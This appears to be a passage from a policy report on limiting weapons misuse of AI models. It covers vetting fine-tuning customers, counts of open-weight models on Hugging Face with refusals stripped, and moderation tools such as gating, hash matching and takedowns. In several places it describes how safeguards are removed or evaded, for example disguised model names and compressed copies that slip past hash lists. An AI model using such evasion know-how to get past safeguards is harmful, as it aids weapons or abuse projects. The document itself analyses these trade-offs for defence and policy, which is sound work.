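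Criminals can also get around identity checks by stealing a legitimate customer's access. In one of Anthropic's cybercrime cases, attackers stole a company's API key (the code that identifies a customer's software) and used it for about three weeks. A vetted biology account would be more valuable to steal. Still, many of the evasions Anthropic found relied on identities that were easy to create. The poxvirus reseller had signed up with a randomly generated email address shortly before the account was used, and even a modest identity check would have made that harder.

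Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably determine intent. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it runs such a programme, but the venom and toxin cases support the point about classifiers. They offer less support for relying on institutional credentials, since both projects belonged to state-backed research programmes and would have had credible ones.

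### The burden on honest researchers

Most scientists lose little from these restrictions. On a general test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. Biologists and chemists lose far more. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding support for scientists* that they would still be limited to Opus-class models for professional work. By then, the company had enrolled only the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models.

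OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". Special access reduces this friction for those who get it, but the conditions suit large institutions. A three-person start-up may have excellent scientists and nobody to name as head of insider threats. It may also be unable to afford the indemnity. Anthropic's plan for research laboratories avoids some of the paperwork by verifying a principal investigator at an academic or non-profit institution, who can then add the rest of the lab. This is convenient, but it leaves the investigator to decide whom to trust. (The plan doesn't unlock the restricted models.)

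Researchers in unsupported countries are even worse off. A hospital scientist studying a local outbreak there can't get access by proving who they are, and the people best able to get around the restriction may be those with state backing.

The burden of vetting customers seems justified for a model that could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, but it is hard to justify for a shop that wants its assistant to sound friendlier. As with audits, a host could vet only customers whose data involves relevant science and just monitor the rest.

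### When a host stops fine-tuning altogether

OpenAI is in effect imposing the strictest possible access control by closing its fine-tuning service in phases. The closure began in May 2026 and will end all new training in January 2027.

OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the decision. In June the company also announced the end of three other developer products: Agent Builder, its evaluation platform and reusable prompts. It seems more likely that OpenAI was simplifying its product line than responding to weapons risk. It also gave active customers eight months' notice, which doesn't suggest an emergency. Safety may have contributed to the decision, but there is no public evidence that it did.

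Whatever OpenAI's reason for closing its fine-tuning service, the effect is the same as a detector that flags everyone. If ten of 100,000 jobs were malicious, the closure would stop all ten, along with 99,990 honest ones. That would be a very large number of honest jobs to block for safety, but how much customers lose depends on how well they can manage without fine-tuning.

Some customers will manage easily without a tuned model. OpenAI shut down tuned versions of several older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on 23 October 2026 and recommended newer standard models as replacements. A newer model with clear instructions may do everything a support team once needed a tuned model for. A company with an unusual programming language or its own laboratory notation is more likely to need another fine-tuning service.

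Microsoft's existing customers can keep fine-tuning models there, and others can use Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab is focusing on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Customers can now fine-tune the company's own model, Inkling, on Tinker.

This move could help malicious customers, because Tinker lets them download their tuned weights and OpenAI never did. They may also start from a better model, because the tuned models on OpenAI's retirement list date from 2025 or earlier and open-weight models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's withdrawal will probably reduce its own exposure to misuse more than it reduces the total risk.

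## What can a platform do once model weights can be downloaded?

A customer who downloads tuned weights from a service such as Tinker can upload them to a model repository, where anyone can copy them. A repository has less control than any other kind of host because it can't monitor how people use a downloaded model or recall copies after it takes a file down.

Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who publishes a repository gives every other user an irrevocable licence to copy and adapt its contents through the site. If the owner closes the account, Hugging Face tries to delete the files within 90 days, but not other users' copies. The company may remove any content it has concerns about, including those copies, but it has to find each one.

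Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, a feature that lets people use models in a web browser. Spaces run in the cloud, so the company could filter requests much as other hosts do. Only 3% of the image tools audited by the European non-profit AI Forensics had any moderation, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. A US senator then wrote to the company about Spaces, in a letter posted by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

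### Counting stripped models

Published counts of Hugging Face models stripped of their safeguards differ widely because researchers used different methods. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Counting tags is simple, but it misses stripped models that uploaders didn't tag and includes any tagged models that still refuse harmful requests.

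*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards by tracing which models were built from which. A model's page often names the model it came from and the data its maker used. The researchers used this information to build a network of 17,104 models, labelled 1,218 of them as lacking safeguards, and trained a program to infer the status of the rest. A model probably lacks safeguards if its maker started from a model without them and trained it on data known to be harmful. The researchers tested 84 of the identified models, chosen at random, and all of them lacked safeguards. By the 3/*n* rule, probably fewer than about 3.6% of the identified models are mistakes.

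That count also includes some models that never had safeguards to remove, though. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, is a base model that Mistral released without any.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the largest count, 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. 10a Labs searched by keyword and had GPT-5 sort the results, but didn't check the sorting against human judgement. Only 3,471 of the repositories held original altered models. Another 8,164 held compressed copies, which are easier to run on an ordinary computer, and the rest held merged models or harmful datasets. One altered model can therefore appear in the total several times.

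Because of these differences, the counts can't show whether the number of stripped models is rising or falling. The July figure is lower than the March one, but it includes only models identified by their tags, while 10a Labs also searched for other signs.

None of the counts measures weapons uplift. Lin and colleagues studied sexual role-play and storytelling, hacking, and malicious code. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications built on such models and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious, but that category covers uses such as fraud and malware. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. About 41% of the entries were also small models, with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops. Removing a small model's refusals doesn't give it the knowledge of a large one.

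A total would be a poor measure of the danger even if it were exact. An attacker doesn't add together the help from thousands of models, so what matters is roughly

*help available = largest uplift from any one model the attacker can find and run*

One altered copy of a very capable model could add much more risk than ten thousand weak models, which may add none. A more useful count would cover only altered versions of base models that experts had found could give meaningful help with weapons. The small size of most entries on the site isn't very reassuring, because Stokel-Walker also found altered versions of several recent and much stronger open-weight models there.

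### What Hugging Face forbids

The clauses on harmful content and malicious software in Hugging Face's content policy don't mention chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces bans on harassment, sexual content without consent, sexual content involving minors, and "Terrorist Content or Content that glorifies violence" in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Its *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces a separate clause banning "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices".

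Hugging Face emphasizes personal harms deliberately. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, it explains that it based its approach on consent, including consent to how people's identities appear. Consent is a good principle for judging deepfakes, but it doesn't help a moderator judge a model that answers questions about pathogens, because that model doesn't depict anyone.

Hugging Face could still remove such a model. It bans unlawful content, and according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, it reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories if developments in AI create new risks. A weapons clause would mostly make the decision easier to predict and defend, as with suspending a customer.

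What a weapons clause covered would depend on its wording. The ban on hacking content depends on what someone "designed" the content to do. Another clause, which ConductAtlas indexes as a duty on Australian users, requires uploaders to minimise the risk that their content "could be used to generate" child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A weapons clause based on "could be used to generate" could cover a general-purpose model that no longer refuses, but one based on "designed" would probably miss it unless the uploader had advertised it for weapons.

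### A model marketed for cyberattacks

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader was still offering another stripped version of GLM-5.3, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders were also advertising models for offensive security. Hugging Face didn't respond when asked why it had removed one such model and left others up.

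The removed model plainly fell under the ban on content designed for unauthorised access, because its purpose was in its name. The version that stayed up is harder to judge under that rule but may be just as capable. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could develop working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. An uploader can rewrite a model's name and description in a minute without changing what it can do.

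A rule about stated purpose therefore works best against people who are open about what they are doing. Someone sharing a model to help with biological weapons would have good reason to call it something else. Some uploaders of image models already do this. In *Monet*, a study of image models made for harmful uses, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 66 whose names disguised sensitive words with symbols or altered spellings.

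GitHub, the code-sharing site, considers more evidence of purpose: how a project's makers have configured and marketed it, what kind of support they offer, and what its documentation and links contain. This is harder to evade than a check of the title. However, the rule covers child abuse material, extremist propaganda and sexual images made without consent, and doesn't mention weapons either.

Judging models only by capability would exclude too many of them. A model good enough at biology to help a weapons project could also help a vaccine laboratory. Because refusals are so easy to remove, a strict capability rule would also exclude many ordinary open-weight models that still refuse dangerous requests.

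*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) explains why models don't fit the usual methods of moderation. A model contains content, because it can memorise and reproduce parts of its training data, so a repository might become liable for hosting the model. But a model is also an open-ended tool, and its effects depend on what people do with it elsewhere. Moderators can't judge a file of weights by reading it, as they could a weapons manual, and they can't review everything the model might write.

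Gorwa and Veale also point out that one model can do more damage than one piece of content, since someone can connect the model to a system that keeps producing harmful material. This can happen even if the original developer intended no harm, because others can build on a general-purpose model later. Both features make it hard for a repository to decide what it is responsible for.

Hugging Face struggled with an early case in 2022, when a YouTuber uploaded a language model trained on a collection of more than 130 million posts from an abusive message board. The company had no content policy at the time. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model available with stronger warnings, but without the features that let visitors try it in a browser or deploy it with one click. Staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers might have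 used this one to improve hate speech detection.

The chief executive's first suggestion would have made the model harder for casual visitors to use but left it available to people with more technical skill. That is a sensible compromise when most of the harm comes from casual misuse. For weapons, the people who still had access would include some of those most able to use the model.

### Gates, rankings and fingerprints

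A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the safeguards inside model files as immature, so repositories can't rely on them and need their own controls. Hugging Face usually acts after a complaint, and Lin and colleagues describe it as intervening only when users report a model.

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This lets the uploader respond, but a detailed public report about a model that could help with weapons might lead attackers to it. Researchers would need a private way to report such models.

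In 2023, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* listed the company's options for models that users flag as high risk. It can make the model less visible, ask the uploader to restrict downloads or make the model private, or disable access.

Restricting downloads, also called gating, means that visitors have to accept conditions or provide information before getting the files. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), users often have to share only their username and email address with the model's author, though some authors ask for more. This discourages casual downloads and records which accounts got access. It is far weaker than OpenAI's checks on biology researchers, because an email address is easy to create and the author who decides whom to admit may be the person who removed the safeguards. To control access to weapons knowledge, Hugging Face would have to set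 the conditions itself and verify who was applying.

Search demotion requires even less of users. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy includes "Unranking the Content" among its enforcement steps. Demotion makes a model harder for curious visitors to find by browsing, but anyone with a direct link can still download it. Someone seeking a particular model may have found that link on a forum without ever using the site's search.

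Hash matching can find copies of a model that a platform has already banned. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash, even if their names and descriptions differ. Platforms could therefore share the hashes of banned models and automatically block uploads that match, without having to send each other the dangerous files.

However, almost any change to a file changes its hash, so compressing a model gives it a new hash even when the compressed version behaves much like the original. About two thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs counted held compressed versions, which a list of only the originals' hashes would miss. A platform could add the hash of every version it finds. It could also use the links that Lin and colleagues mapped to trace a banned model's descendants, if uploaders had recorded where their models came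 from.

Hugging Face already scans uploads for malicious code in partnership with the company Protect AI, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The scan protects the computers of people who download models, but doesn't test what the models will write.

A platform could test the capabilities of the models it hosts. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics gave popular image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face the same short request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven of the top nine did so. It then built a prototype that automates this kind of test and ran it on Spaces. The test is fairly easy because the tools are already running and the result is obvious from the image. To test whether a model helps with weapons, a platform would have to start the model first, and experts would have to judge whether its answers were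 correct.

Lin and colleagues considered it unrealistic to test every model. Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and each takes at least ten minutes to install. Installing them one after another on a single machine would take

*700,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 13 years*

A university team couldn't realistically do that, but 1,000 machines could do it in about five days. The full job would take considerably more computing than this, because today's largest models need much more hardware and the tests themselves would add time. A large company could still test a well-chosen part of its collection. Installing only the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues identified would take one machine about 80 days.

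As with hosted fine-tuning, experts would need to test each base model only once with its refusals removed. After that, they would need to test only the versions trained on new scientific data, and an automatic test could check whether the other versions still refused harmful requests. For the most capable base models, Hugging Face could withhold altered versions until they passed, so that it wouldn't have to track down copies later.

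### Banned models that came back

Users can quickly undo a platform's ban, as they did after the image-sharing site Civitai tightened its rules. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people. It gave the original uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that over 5,000 of them ended up on Hugging Face.

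Many of the copies had names like "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. The archivists built a separate website where people could look up a banned model by its old name, link or hash and find the new copy. As a result, demoting models in Hugging Face's search results hardly mattered. 404 Media also used the website to trace the copies, using details of deleted models that two University of Zurich researchers had collected. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find the copies.

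But most of the banned models may not have come back there. The Zurich researchers found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so 5,000 copies would be at most a tenth of them. Others may have survived on private computers or other websites. The archivists had probably saved the most popular models first, and they were still working when 404 Media published its report. Even so, the ban seems to have made many models harder to get.

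Wang and colleagues looked at a wider range of harmful image models on eight sites. One site is an archive that publishes no content policy, and 997 of the models it listed had disappeared from Civitai after a ban. Those 997 are about 12% of the 8,318 harmful models on the archive and about 4% of the 23,947 found across all eight sites, though the study's summary wrongly gives 12% as the share of the total. Neither percentage is the share of banned models that survive, because the researchers didn't count the banned models that had vanished everywhere.

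The archive depended heavily on Hugging Face to store its files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which only 424 accounts had uploaded. About 80% of the repositories had a missing or empty description, which gave users little reason to report them. Users who evaded Civitai's ban therefore still relied on another large platform, which could have removed many of the files by investigating a few hundred accounts.

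Language models spread in a similar way. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other leading platforms. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each altered model and concluded that removing the originals does little to reduce availability.

That conclusion is reasonable for popular models but may not hold for every model. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 compressed copies, more than nine each, so other models must have had far fewer. An average also can't show how many models had no copies. Removing a model without copies soon after it appeared might work well.

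10a Labs suggests that acting against the accounts that make the compressed versions would have more effect, because three accounts produced 52% of them. One of those accounts and its models have since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of the models are still available elsewhere.

Image models are only a partial guide to weapons models. Hundreds of people joined the effort to save Civitai's models because many people wanted to use them. Far fewer would organise to preserve a model for making pathogens, and those who did would risk attracting the police. However, a single surviving copy could be enough for a weapons project, so a ban that removed 90% of copies would achieve less than it would for deepfakes.

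### Notices under European law

In the European Union, a company may not be free to ignore reports of illegal material. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires service providers to evaluate notices of illegal content and respond to them, according to *EU Notices of Illegal Content*, a report by Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. A precise notice can help a platform that doesn't otherwise know what a file contains.

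A notice is much less useful if the model isn't illegal. Sexual images of children are illegal wherever someone posts them, but a language model doesn't obviously become illegal content when it stops refusing dangerous requests. Someone reporting one as a weapons risk would have to explain which law the file itself breaks, rather than what a criminal might do with it. That would probably be easier for a dataset of instructions for making a weapon.

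The Act also has stricter rules for the largest services. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that the European Commission can apply these rules to platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU's population visit each month. National authorities enforce the lighter rules for other services. The Commission placed ChatGPT under the stricter rules in August 2026. A repository that mainly serves developers may never have that many visitors, although the models on it can reach many more people through other companies' products.

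When Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2024, repositories fell between the laws on platforms and the laws on AI, and largely regulated themselves, but regulators have since begun to pay attention. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the European Commission was examining claims about sexual images on the site and had pointed to both the Digital Services Act and new provisions of the AI Act. Those claims don't concern weapons, but a repository that builds a better system for handling one kind of harmful model could use it for others.

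The law could also make moderation easier for outsiders to judge. According to the European Commission, companies must report at least once a year on how much content they removed and how often their automated systems make mistakes. Hosting companies must also report how many notices they received. These figures would be especially useful if they separated weapons from other subjects. An uploader who thinks Hugging Face has made a mistake can complain and then go to an independent dispute body. ConductAtlas quotes the company's commitment to take part in that process in good faith.

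Informal notices can also get models removed, though not reliably. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models in the article after Transformer sent it links to them.

### Whom does removal stop?

The main argument against taking down models stripped of their refusals is that skilled people can download the original model and do the same to it for very little money. Taking down somebody else's version may delay them by only an afternoon.

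Most people can't remove a model's safeguards, so a ready-made download gives them something they would otherwise have to learn to make. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a site full of such models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a big difference between that and distributing the modified models to everyone.

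Both arguments are right about different people, and their importance depends on how many people fall into each group:

*people stopped = people who want the model × share who can't make one × share of those who can't find another copy*

Suppose 100 people want a particular stripped model, 80 of them can't make one, and a quarter of those 80 can't find another copy. Removing it stops 20 people. If several platforms removed it together and half of the 80 couldn't find a copy, it would stop 40. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

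The share of people who can't make their own altered models is probably falling. 10a Labs reports that software released in late 2025 automated much of the work, and that the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. This weakens the case for takedowns, though running a very large model still requires expensive hardware or a hosting service that will accept it.

Convenience also appears to matter. 10a Labs found that developers were publishing about 30 new applications a month using such models in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase started months before the new software appeared, at about the time a service that made models easy to install was maturing. Instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned that service, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The timing could be a coincidence, but it suggests that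 many developers use whatever is easiest to install.

People planning mass murder are likely to be more persistent than people building chatbots, so inconvenience should deter them less. Those who give up may also be the least capable, and in the Cambridge trial almost all novices failed to complete the core laboratory tasks even with a model's help.

But a trained biologist might know how to grow a virus without knowing how to alter a language model. Downloading a model that someone else has already altered could be that person's only practical option, so removing it could matter much more than the average effect on users suggests. An organised group is harder to stop this way because only one member needs to know how to alter a model.

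### Research and security work

People also have good reasons to use models that don't refuse. Security teams write attack code to test their own systems, and an ordinary model may refuse to help. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't mean anyone will use it for harm. 10a Labs found that 75% of the applications it studied could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes.

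People in the field are divided. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called such models "certainly problematic". Andrew Arditi, who helped establish the science behind one method of removing refusals, said he felt "a bit torn".

Safety researchers also need unsafe models. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss and Angell and colleagues' method for estimating rare failures both relied on deliberately unsafe versions of a model. Egler and colleagues found when choosing a model for their auditor that refusals can obstruct even work to counter weapons.

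But the argument about skilled users also applies to researchers. A laboratory that can study a stripped model can often make one and keep it private, as OpenAI did. Removing public copies would barely hinder that laboratory, but it would be a greater obstacle for students, small security firms and researchers who want to check a published result on exactly the same model.

A repository could reduce that burden by basing restrictions on what models can do. It could leave most small stripped models available and require verified access only for altered versions of base models that experts had found to give meaningful help with weapons. A security firm could still download thousands of models without applying, and a biosecurity laboratory could apply for access to the rest. Hugging Face's right to act on new risks seems broad enough to allow this, but the restriction would achieve much less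 if another site offered the same files to anyone.
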